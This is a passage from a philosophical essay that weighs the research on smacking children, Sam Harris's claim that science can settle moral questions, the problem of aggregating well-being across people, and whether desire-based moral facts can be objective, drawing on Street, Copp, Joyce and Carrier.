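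Another method tests for influence in both directions. Heilmann, Kelly and colleagues found that among children with complete records, worse behaviour at age three predicted more physical punishment at five, which in turn predicted worse behaviour at seven. This suggests that difficult behaviour leads to smacking, which then makes the behaviour worse.

A third approach uses experiments designed to test something other than smacking. The American government assigned families at random to Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children. Parents in the programme cut down on smacking, and the larger the cut, the more their children's aggression fell. But Head Start also changed other things, including how much parents read to their children, so the reduction in smacking may not explain all of the fall in aggression.

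Each of these designs has a different weakness, but most of their results point in the same direction. Doctors came to accept that smoking causes lung cancer on roughly this kind of evidence, and Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues rely on the criteria for judging causation that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. Still, the British team say that their analyses cannot establish causality. Two of the team also signed the *BMJ* editorial, which calls physical punishment "universally harmful".

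### The dissenters

Robert Larzelere, an American parenting specialist, has argued for decades that researchers mistake children's existing difficult behaviour for an effect of smacking. In the 2010 study, he, Cox and Smith reanalysed what they considered the strongest evidence against smacking, using data on 785 children aged six to nine. The original researchers had sorted children into three groups by their initial behaviour and found that smacking predicted more antisocial behaviour two years later. Larzelere and colleagues got the same result, but in the same analysis grounding and psychotherapy also appeared to make children worse. When they measured initial behaviour more fully, all the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

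This is good evidence that sorting the children into three crude groups by behaviour did not allow for enough of the differences between them. Within the worst-behaved group, the worst children presumably received the most of everything, from smacks to therapy. It is weaker evidence that smacking has no effect, because a sample of 785 can easily miss a small one. Children of six to nine have also usually been smacked for years. If early smacks had already made some of them aggressive, allowing for their aggression at the start of the study would hide that part of the harm.

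Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues list this paper among the studies in which physical punishment predicted worse behaviour, but Heilmann, Mehay and colleagues, a group that also includes Gershoff, list it among those that found no link.

The latest analysis is by Larzelere, Gunnoe and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving the Contradictory Conclusions from Three Reviews of Controlled Longitudinal Studies*. According to Dolan (2024), in *Does spanking harm child development?*, they pooled 47 studies with 12,727 participants and analysed them in two ways. When they compared children who started with the same behaviour score, smacking looked harmful but accounted for only 0.64 per cent of the variation in disruptive behaviour. When they looked at how much each child's score changed, smacking looked very slightly helpful and accounted for less than 0.1 per cent.

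Two invented examples show how the answer can depend on the method. Suppose Sam usually scores 60 for bad behaviour and Lily usually scores 40, but both happen to score 50 in the first survey. Sam's parents smack him and Lily's don't. A year later, both are back to their usual scores. Anyone who compares children with equal starting scores will think that smacking made Sam worse. Now suppose that Sam's parents smack him only during a bad patch that would have ended anyway. Anyone who looks at the change in his score will think that smacking improved his behaviour. The first method tends to make smacking look worse than it is and the second tends to make it look better, so the true effect may well lie between the two results.

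Larzelere and his colleagues call these effects trivial, which is partly a matter of arithmetic and partly a judgement. An effect that accounts for 0.64 per cent of the variation corresponds to a *d* of about 0.16, half the size of the 2016 average. If 5 per cent of unsmacked children behave badly enough to need treatment, a shift of that size would raise the figure to about 7 per cent among smacked children. An increase that hardly matters for one family might still matter for a country.

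Larzelere also argues that it is useful to give two open-handed swats to a defiant child between two and six who refuses to stay in time-out. Small randomised trials at a single clinic tested this in the 1980s, and he reads them as showing that it worked better than letting the child leave. Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues reply that the groups differed before the trials began, and that the advantage is not significant after adjusting for this. Even on Larzelere's reading, briefly shutting the child in a room worked just as well on average, though the clinic's researchers doubted that most homes had a suitable room.

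### How much of the moral claim this settles

The two camps agree that frequent or severe hitting does harm, and neither finds that ordinary smacking improves children's behaviour in the long run by more than a negligible amount. They disagree about occasional, mild smacking of young children, which probably does little harm on average and may do almost none.

To get from these findings to a moral conclusion, one needs an argument like this:

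1. Smacking hurts a child.
2. It does no lasting good that a gentler method would not do as well.
3. It is wrong to hurt a child unless this does some good that gentler methods would not.
4. So it is wrong to smack a child.

The research supports step 2 fairly well, though some doubt remains about the most defiant toddlers. No study of children bears on step 3. Almost everybody accepts that step, so it is easy to overlook, and the conclusion then seems to follow directly from the data. By Arnhart's standard, the natural desire to care for one's children would support step 3 for most parents. Harris would say that pain lowers well-being and that the child's well-being counts.

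Some opponents of smacking do not rely on step 2. The *BMJ* editorial argues separately that children have a human right to protection from violence, and that nobody objects when the state intervenes to protect an adult from family violence. A husband who slapped his wife could not defend himself with a study showing that slapped wives were no more depressed than others five years later. If children have the same right, smacking would be wrong even if all of Larzelere's numbers were correct.

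If a flawless study found that smacking children slightly improved their behaviour at fifteen, someone who objects to smacking because of its results ought to reconsider, but someone who objects on grounds of rights need not. Evidence can show parents that smacking defeats their own aims, but it cannot show which of these two objections is right.

### Measuring how well a life goes

Placing outcomes on Harris's map requires measuring well-being, but most of the smacking studies measured something narrower. The survey behind the 2010 reanalysis asked mothers whether their child cheats or tells lies, breaks things deliberately or is disobedient at school, so a timid, unhappy child could get an excellent score. The same mothers reported how often they smacked, and a mother in a bad mood might exaggerate both the smacking and the bad behaviour. When another team asked the children instead, smacking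 was associated with less aggression among four- to seven-year-olds and more among eight- to eleven-year-olds.

Researchers commonly ask adults to rate how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10, or prompt them during the day to report how they feel. The two methods can give different answers. In criticising Harris, the anthropologist Scott Atran pointed out that Americans in Daniel Kahneman's research enjoyed watching television and did not much enjoy looking after their children. Few parents would conclude that watching television is better than raising children. They might say that raising children makes life more worthwhile, though not more pleasant from hour to hour. Collecting more ratings of either kind would not tell researchers whether well-being means a worthwhile life or a pleasant one. The philosopher Simon Blackburn made a similar objection in his review of Harris's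 book. A pleasure-seeker and a person leading Aristotle's active life will have different brain states, and Blackburn thought the question of which state is better was moral, not empirical.

Comparing scores between people raises a further problem. We can check two thermometers against the same water, but if Ravi and Lena both answer 7, we have no common sample to check their answers against. Lena may never give anything more than an 8. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, and that anyone who compares them is making a value judgement.

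That seems too strict. We compare people all the time, and nobody seriously doubts that a man with a broken leg is worse off than a man with a blister. Life satisfaction scores are also informative. People who report low satisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them, and friends' ratings of a person tend to agree with that person's own. With large groups, differences in how people use the scale may partly cancel out, but not if the groups themselves use it differently, as people in different countries may. Even a reliable ranking would not show that the step from 3 to 4 matters as much as the step from 8 to 9, which we have to assume before adding scores together.

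### Three people and two policies

Suppose that all of this has been solved. We have a perfect instrument that measures well-being from 0 to 10, and a point means the same for everyone. A village of three people must choose between two policies, and the instrument predicts these results:

| | Ravi | Lena | Joe | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Policy B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

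A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, will choose A, while someone who thinks the worst-off person should come first will choose B, even though both accept every number in the table.

They disagree about how much Joe's gain should count against the others' losses. Changing from A to B takes three points each from Ravi and Lena and gives Joe three, so the village loses six points to gain three. B is the better policy only if a point for Joe, because he is worse off, counts for more than two points for the others. Studying the three people's brains, health or desires will not show whether it does. A more accurate instrument might correct a 9 to an 8.7, but the same question would arise with the new numbers.

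We could ask people which village they would join if they did not know whose place they would have. In A they would have an equal chance of getting 9, 9 or 3, which averages 7, and in B they would be certain to get 6. Some would take the gamble and some would not. A survey could count them, but we could treat the majority's answer as the fair one only by assuming that fairness is whatever most people would choose without knowing their own place.

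This creates a difficulty for Harris's landscape. He allows for many peaks, but each point has only one height, so the well-being of everyone at that point must be combined into one number. The village under policy A is a single point, and its height is 7 if we average the three people's scores and 3 if we take the lowest. We can't draw the landscape without choosing a rule for combining people's well-being, and different rules will put the peaks in different places even when the facts are the same. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah complained that Harris ends up with something very like utilitarianism and pushes its familiar problems aside.

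Some policies can be compared without a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's. If a policy gave Ravi 5, Lena 5 and Joe 2, everyone would be worse off than under A, so one could reject it without such a rule. Harris's world of universal misery is so persuasive because it is a case like this. Slavery and most real disputes do require a rule, because somebody gains.

Outcomes may not settle even whether parents should smack their children. An average effect close to zero is compatible with no effect on anyone, or with a small benefit to a few very defiant children and a small harm to many others. In the second case, a rule for all parents would have to put the interests of one group of children ahead of the other's.

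### Medicine, and the argument since 2010

Harris mainly answers his critics by comparing morality with medicine. Doctors know a great deal about health, even though nobody can define it precisely and what counts as good health at seventy has changed. They keep working even if a philosopher asks why constant vomiting should count as unhealthy. Harris thinks a science of morality can likewise ignore anyone who asks why well-being matters. He adds that scientists in every field start from values they cannot prove, such as respect for evidence.

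The American physicist Sean Carroll has been one of his most persistent critics. In blog posts in 2010 he objected that there is no single definition of well-being, that it is not self-evident that morality consists in maximising it, and that there is no simple way to add it up across people. In *Moral Realism*, a later post directed at Carrier, Carroll (2011) agrees that science makes assumptions but argues that morality needs further ones. He would be content for people to state these openly and argue about them, but warns that they look less obvious once they have to distinguish the well-being of individuals from that of groups.

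The comparison with medicine works for a single patient who wants to get well. But when a patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, the doctor can tell her that she will probably die without it, but can't show from medical knowledge alone that living matters more than her faith. Doctors also have to ration treatment. If two patients need the same liver, tests can show that the younger would gain more years and that the older will die sooner without it. The doctors then face the same kind of choice as the village, and medical science alone doesn't settle it.

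Harris's 2013 essay contest, which prompted Carrier's argument, offered a prize to the winner and a larger one to anyone who changed Harris's mind. More than 400 people entered. The judge, the philosopher Russell Blackford, chose an essay by Ryan Born, who taught philosophy. Born argued that medicine does not show that health is valuable, and that Harris had likewise assumed, not discovered, that well-being is what matters and that we ought to maximise it. Harris published a reply and did not award the larger prize.

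The dispute continues in much the same terms. Bevan (2026) defends Harris's position in *Science can tell us right from wrong*, a June article in a Cambridge student newspaper. He argues that justice, love and truth could not matter in a universe without conscious beings, and concludes that all values depend on well-being. He also points out that climate science and medicine study very complicated systems, yet nobody infers that every answer in those fields is equally good.

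The second point is right, and it answers the objection that well-being is too complicated to study. The first proves less than Bevan needs. Perhaps nothing would matter without minds, but that doesn't show that only well-being matters. Someone can think that truth matters only because there are people to know it, and still want to know a truth that will make them unhappy.

The science writer Carlos Orsi disagrees with Bevan in *Science, morals, and policy* (November 2026). Bevan used slavery as an example of a society that was plainly mistaken about well-being. Orsi argues that the example relies on a hidden premise, because the fact that people want to be free shows that slavery is wrong only if we also hold that people's wishes deserve respect. In his view, science can "clarify trade-offs and probable consequences", but we need values to decide which consequences to accept. He thinks that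 keeping the two apart lets the public see which values lie behind a decision that a politician presents as scientific.

The argument over banning smacking shows what Orsi has in mind. Larzelere opposed a ban in his evidence to the Welsh parliament, *Consultation on the Children (Abolition of Defence of Reasonable Punishment) (Wales) Bill*, and pointed to Sweden, which banned smacking in 1979. Alleged assaults there on children under seven by people they knew rose from 99 a year in 1981 to 2,157 in 2010. Supporters of bans say that people had become more willing to report such assaults. According to the *BMJ* editorial, the share of reports leading to prosecution in Sweden stayed steady or fell. WHO, which favours bans, cites a study of 24 countries in which physical punishment became more common in three of the nine that had banned it, and less common in nine of the fifteen that had not.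 Better records could settle whether bans reduce violence. Even if bans don't reduce it, a parliament could still ask whether to ban smacking on the grounds that children have a right to the same protection as adults, and Orsi leaves that kind of question to values.

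## Whether facts that depend on desires are objective

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people reared under the same conditions as hive bees. Worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, or drive them out to starve when the hive no longer needs them, and a queen kills her rivals. Darwin hardly doubted that unmarried women in these conditions would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering. He thought that these people would have a conscience, as any social animal with a powerful enough mind would, but that it would approve of different things from ours.

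Anyone who equates the good with the satisfaction of evolved desires has to say whether Darwin's imaginary women, who live like hive bees and think it good to kill their brothers, would be mistaken. According to Fales, Arnhart holds that social insects have no moral norms because they lack reason and foresight, but Darwin's women have both. If Arnhart's principle applies to them, they are right to call the killing good, because it satisfies a natural desire and their whole society approves of it. Moral Apologetics' *The Moral Poverty of Evolutionary Naturalism* argues that Darwin's account explains morality away, because it explains how people could have come to believe in objective moral facts, perhaps wrongly, but not how there could be any. That goes too far, since many true beliefs have evolutionary explanations, including the belief that cliffs are dangerous. But the hive example does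 make it doubtful that a fact about desires could be objective in every sense.

### Three meanings of "objective"

A claim may be objective in that it is true whatever anyone believes, in that it is true whatever anyone wants, or in that it holds for every rational being. Some claims are objective in one of these senses and not in another:

| Claim | True whatever anyone believes | True whatever anyone wants | Holds for every rational being |
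|---|---|---|---|
| Seven is a prime number | yes | yes | yes |
| Arsenic is dangerous to eat | yes | yes | no |
| Dancing is a reason to go to the party | yes | no | no |
| There is a reason to avoid false beliefs | yes | no | yes, if any desire at all supplies one |

Arsenic would poison us even if we all craved it, though a rational creature with a different chemistry might eat it safely. The last two rows follow Schroeder's theory, in which some reasons depend on a particular desire and others come with having any desire at all.

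Claims about what satisfies human desires are objective in the sense that believing them does not make them true. Lonnie was wrong about the milk, and a whole society can be wrong about which way of life will satisfy its members. Carrier means this when he says moral facts are true independently of anyone's opinion or culture. Carroll illustrates Carrier's position with the claim that bears are scary, which is true for you and me but not for Superman. Whether a bear is scary depends on both the bear and whoever meets it, and we can be wrong about either.

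Moral claims that depend on desires are not objective in the sense of holding whatever anyone wants. Kaufman (2017), in *Poetic Naturalism*, thinks that unless morality is objective in this sense, as arithmetic is, choosing cruelty over kindness is no more wrong than choosing vanilla ice cream over chocolate. This comparison is unfair to the desire view. Someone who orders vanilla when they would have enjoyed chocolate more has made a small mistake, and a cruel man may have made a very large one about what he wants from life. But Kaufman is right about a cruel man who has made no such mistake, because the desire view gives no ground for saying that he chose wrongly.

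These claims also do not hold for every rational being. They hold for nearly all human beings because of the natural desires Arnhart describes, but the women in Darwin's imagined hive are rational too, and different things are good for them.

### Whether this counts as moral realism

The strict definition of moral realism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes views that ground moral facts in desires as anti-realist, along with constructivism and relativism, even though most anti-realists want to explain morality in natural terms. *Varieties of Moral Naturalism* (Copp 2012) also treats moral naturalism as a kind of realism, so on this usage the desire view is neither moral realism nor moral naturalism.

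In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street points out that realists accept some links between moral facts and attitudes. Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, so his depravity depends on what he valued. But realists hold that, given what he valued, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thinks or feels about it.

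Street then asks what would happen to a supposed value if our attitudes changed. On Railton's account, a long life is part of Ann's good if, with full information, she would want herself to want one. If Ann changed so that she would no longer want this with full information, a long life would stop being part of her good. Ann can change what is good for her by changing what she values, so Street classes Railton's account of a person's good as anti-realist. A realist would say that a long life was still good for Ann and that she had stopped caring about something valuable.

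A defender of the desire view could try to avoid the label by tying the word "good" to the desires that human beings actually have. Killing one's brothers would then have been bad even if we had evolved to want to. Street calls this move "rigidifying", and it removes an embarrassing implication. But the women in the hive could tie their word to their own desires. We and they would then mean different things by "good", so we would not be disagreeing, and neither side would be in error. The defender would again face the Moral Twin Earth problem.

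Much of this dispute is over the word "realism," which a defender of the desire view can give up without dropping any claim about what people want. The word matters more when the defender also wants to say that the women in the hive are wrong.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street classifies theories carefully because she has an argument against those she counts as realist. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People everywhere tend to think they have reason to stay alive, help their families, return favours and shun those who harm them. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have endangered themselves and their young, and so left fewer descendants. She thinks selection acted on basic tendencies, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, rather than on moral judgements themselves, and that these tendencies shaped the judgements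 people later learned to make. If we had evolved like lions, a mother might feel no lasting grievance against a male who killed her young, and our considered morality would probably reflect that.

Realists who accept this have to say how selection's influence is related to the independent truths about value that they believe in. Street offers them two options and argues that neither works:

- **There is no relation.** Selection then pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. A boat might drift there, but it would be an astonishing coincidence, so most of our judgements about value are probably false.
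- **There is a relation.** Selection must then have favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value, much as it favoured cheetahs that could run fast. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks that it loses to a simpler one. People who felt that they had reason to look after their children looked after them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.

Street gives three reasons for preferring the simpler hypothesis. Unlike its rival, it does not need independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because the rival leaves it unclear why noticing such truths would help an animal survive. Noticing a fire or a predator obviously helps, but animals get by without detecting very low-frequency radio waves, which are just as real. Finally, the simpler hypothesis explains tendencies that we have come to reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members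 of one's own group. Nobody can explain that tendency by saying that our ancestors saw that outsiders deserved worse treatment.

A realist may reply that people can use reason to correct evolution's influence on their values. Street answers that we can examine one value only by relying on others, so if selection distorted all our values, we would be using distorted values to correct distorted values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that selection did not distort at least one principle, that everyone's good matters equally, because it would hardly have favoured people who believed it. They seem right about selection. But the fact that evolution did not produce a belief is no evidence that the belief is true, and realists still have to explain how anyone came to know it.

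*Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument* sums up the argument as a claim about justification, that we have no right to assume our moral beliefs happen by luck to match independent truths about value. The argument does not prove that there are no such truths. It also depends on claims about the evolution of the human mind, which Street calls speculations.

### Why desire escapes most of it

On the desire view, things are good for us because we want them, so evolution helped to make certain things good by giving us certain desires. The match between what we evolved to want and what is good for us is therefore not a coincidence. For example, broken bones are bad for us, and evolutionary theory predicts that we would think so. Street finds this no more surprising than the fact that people tend to live near their own homes. On this view, broken bones are bad for us because selection made us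 hate having them, and we still hold that attitude when we compare it with everything else we value.

Physical pain looks like the best counterexample, since it seems bad whatever anyone's attitude to it. Street's reply turns to what makes a sensation a pain. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature that has it wants it to stop, then its badness depends on that creature's attitude. If someone can like a pain, it is no longer obvious that the pain is bad. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in the leg. He has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to end it.

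Street's challenge still applies to part of the desire view. The view includes a general principle, that what is good for people is what they would want for themselves under suitable conditions, and rivals think that the good is pleasure or flourishing instead. Defenders who claim that this principle is true whatever anyone's attitudes have to explain how natural selection enabled us to recognise it. They can reply that the principle explains what it is for something to matter to a creature, and is not itself another value. That may be enough for a theory of one person's good. The premise that everyone's interests count equally is harder to defend, because the desires that selection gave us favour our own kin. If the premise rests only on the fact that people now care about impartiality, it doesn't apply to those who don't.

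### Copp's reply and Street's answer

Copp, whose theory makes moral truth depend on which code would best meet a society's needs, answered Street in 2008. He accepted that selection and moral truth are related, but denied that our ancestors needed any power to detect moral truth as such. People whose shared rules helped them cooperate would usually have had more surviving children than people whose rules did not. Selection would therefore have pushed moral beliefs roughly towards the rules a society needs, which on Copp's theory are the true ones. This "quasi-tracking", as he called it, gets beliefs close enough to the truth for reflection to correct the remaining errors, including prejudice against outsiders.

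Street replied that Copp's explanation works only for someone who already accepts his theory of what makes moral claims true, whereas she had asked how creatures shaped by selection could know which such theory is correct. The same method could be used to defend almost any moral theory. Someone who believed that people ought above all to spread their genes could show that selection had made their ancestors excellent judges of right and wrong, but that explanation, however neat, would be no evidence for the belief.

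Copp's defenders can object that every explanation of this kind must assume something about its subject. A biologist who explains why we notice snakes assumes that snakes are dangerous. But the biologist needs the danger to explain why noticing snakes was useful, whereas Copp needs only the fact that certain rules helped people to cooperate. Adding that the rules were morally correct does not help explain why those who followed them had more children. Sinclair made a similar complaint about Railton's account of unrest. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* also finds the naturalists' reply unsatisfactory. It distinguishes the claim that selection favoured certain dispositions because they were reliable guides to what we ought to do from the claim that the dispositions it favoured for other reasons happen to be reliable.

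Street also questioned whether Copp's theory was her target. Her dilemma concerns truths about what people have reason to do. If moral facts are only facts about which code would serve a society, it is easy to explain how people could discover them, but someone may still ask whether they have any reason to follow the code. Street concluded that Copp was not a realist about reasons in the sense she had attacked. If he held that everyone has a reason to follow the code regardless of what they want, the dilemma would apply to that claim.

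### Joyce and inescapable authority

Richard Joyce thinks that facts without such authority would not be moral facts. His example in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) is Celadus, whom the Romans force to fight as a gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes. Celadus never agreed to the rules, cares nothing for them and may die if he obeys them. They still apply to him, like Foot's rules of etiquette, but they give him no reason to obey. Joyce argues that people who call murder wrong mean more than that it breaks such a rule. They mean that the murderer has a reason to refrain, whatever he wants and whatever rules he accepts. Since Joyce believes that nobody has such reasons, he concludes that moral claims are false.

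Joyce compares moral words with "tapu", the Polynesian word from which English took "taboo". Europeans could not translate it simply as "forbidden", because a tapu object was supposed to carry a kind of contagious uncleanness. Someone who does not believe in this uncleanness should say that nothing is tapu, rather than that tapu things are merely forbidden. Joyce thinks people who ground morality in desires make the same mistake when they keep the word "wrong" but drop the idea that wrongness gives people inescapable reasons.

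Other words have stayed in use after people gave up a belief they once thought essential to them. Physicists abandoned the long-held idea that some objects are absolutely at rest, but they still say that things move. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) treat vindicating a body of belief and exposing it as error as two ends of a continuum, which fits these cases better than calling the beliefs simply true or simply false. Where the desire view falls on that continuum depends on how much of ordinary morality it can keep. It keeps the claim that almost everyone has reason not to be cruel but loses the claim that the contented sadist has such a reason, which is a serious loss to people who use "wrong" chiefly to condemn men like him.

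It is also unclear whether any fact could have the authority Joyce requires. Timothy Williamson defended realism against Street in *Good as Usual* (2025). In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) grants for the sake of argument that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. He argues that even when we know such a truth, we still have to decide what to do. If so, a stance-independent fact has no more hold on the sadist than a fact about desire has. For everyone else, the desire-based fact may have the stronger hold, since it concerns something they already care about.

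### Carrier's rational agents

Carrier makes a much stronger claim in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, where he argues that some moral facts hold for every rational agent that could exist, so that not even a god could alter them. He allows that circumstances change what is right, and says murder would not be immoral if killing people always brought them back to life healed and invigorated. But he thinks the same basic principles would apply in every universe, probably including something like "cause the least unnecessary harm".

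He reaches the principles by what he calls a cascade. An agent that wants to be rational must also want to know whether anything is worth preferring, because ignoring something preferable would be irrational. When it investigated, it would find that it preferred a world in which dealing with others brought more joy than trouble. It would therefore come to value compassion very highly, and perhaps honesty too.

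The step about what is "worth preferring" depends on an ambiguity like the one in "desirable". If the phrase means worth preferring given what the agent already wants, an agent whose only aim is to be rational may investigate and correctly find nothing else worth preferring. If it means worth preferring regardless of what the agent wants, Carrier is assuming the kind of value that he says cannot exist, since he holds that every true "ought" depends on a goal.

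The next step assumes an agent that feels joy and lives among others. Carrier says that a world with one rational agent probably has many, but a claim about every possible universe must also hold in those with only one inhabitant. It must hold too for minds that feel nothing or enjoy only solitude, and such minds could still want to be rational.

Carrier considers an agent that could rewrite all its own emotions. He thinks it would always choose compassion and honesty, because they bring more contentment and a more cooperative society. But that power seems to weaken his argument. Human beings need friends to be happy, but this agent could make itself just as happy counting pebbles, and would then avoid the distress that compassionate people feel when others suffer. Carrier also argues that a cruel agent would have to hate itself or hold false beliefs about itself. But this agent could delete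 the self-hatred and keep its beliefs accurate, since changing a feeling does not require believing anything false.

Such an agent also might not choose contentment. If it cared only about its stamp collection, it would choose whichever emotions would get it more stamps. It might choose honesty if it had to trade with other collectors, and reject compassion because that could tempt it to give stamps away.

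So compassion does not follow from the goal of being rational. Carrier calls the virtues he derives "working examples" and says he does not claim to have proved what is moral, though elsewhere he writes that purely rational agents will always choose compassion. A weaker claim still holds, that wherever there are agents with aims, there are truths about what would serve those aims. This applies in Darwin's hive as well as in Denmark, but the truths differ. Even Carrier's rule about harm, worded the same way in both places, would give different results, because the women in the hive would regard the death of their brothers as necessary.

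*Ethics and Theism* (2025), which appeared in the same special issue as Carrier's paper, reaches the same conclusion about God by a different argument. It argues that some moral truths are necessary, as 2 + 2 = 4 is, and criticises views like Railton's. If that is right, the women in the hive are as wrong as people who think that 2 + 2 = 5. But arithmetic does not depend on what anyone wants, so someone who thinks moral facts depend on desires cannot accept this comparison. And a child who doubts that 2 + 2 = 4 can check by counting pebbles, but there is no comparable way to show the women their mistake.

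### Changing what people want

Schebel asked Arnhart by what standard we should choose desires "when human nature itself is up for grabs". Arnhart mostly responded by doubting that biotechnology could redesign human nature. Even if he is right, the question remains, because drugs and upbringing already alter what people want.

On the desire view, a person clearly has reason to change a desire when the change serves other desires the person keeps. A gambler who wants to save his marriage has good reason to take a drug that ends his craving, and a clinical trial can show whether the drug works.

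The answer is less clear when the change alters the desires a person would use to judge it. Suppose a drug would make Nora indifferent to her friends and perfectly happy alone. Given the same full information, she would hate the idea today, but a year after taking the drug she would be glad she had. Researchers could establish both facts, and Railton's test would give a different result each time. One could count Nora's present wishes because the decision is hers, or her later wishes because she will have them for longer, but neither rule comes from studying what she wants.

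When people shape the desires of those who do not yet exist, there is no earlier self to consult. Arnhart's case against slavery relies partly on the claim that human beings are not adapted to being slaves. A breeder might change that by producing children who wanted only to serve and who flourished at it by their own standards. Their servitude would frustrate none of their desires. Most of us would be appalled, and the desire view can count our horror as a reason for us to stop the breeder. On that view, however, the breeder has no reason to stop if he does not share our horror, and after enough generations there might be nobody left who felt it. Fales could say that the servants still lacked something human beings need to flourish, whether or not they missed it, but he would need a standard of flourishing that does not change when human nature does.

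Parents face a mild version of this problem even without technology, because they decide which of a child's inclinations to encourage. If the good were simply the satisfaction of desire, the safest policy would be to raise children to want very little. Few parents would accept this, because they want their children to have more than contentment. But a child raised to want little would not share that desire.

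Fales wondered whether human beings might evolve better ends, and asked what bearing such ends would have on the standards we should apply now. Someone who grounds morality in desire can make sense of both questions. Many people wish they were less envious or cared more about strangers, and a change in that direction would be better by the standard of what we now want ourselves to want. On this view, the better ends bear on our present conduct only to the extent that we already wish we had them. Fales seems to have had in mind a stronger standard, by which even our deepest wishes might turn out to be poor, and desire cannot supply that.

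On the desire view, what is desirable now is not superior to what could become desirable. People choose by their current desires because they have no others to choose by. Women in Darwin's hive who could design their descendants would have the same kind of reason to breed out any fondness for brothers.
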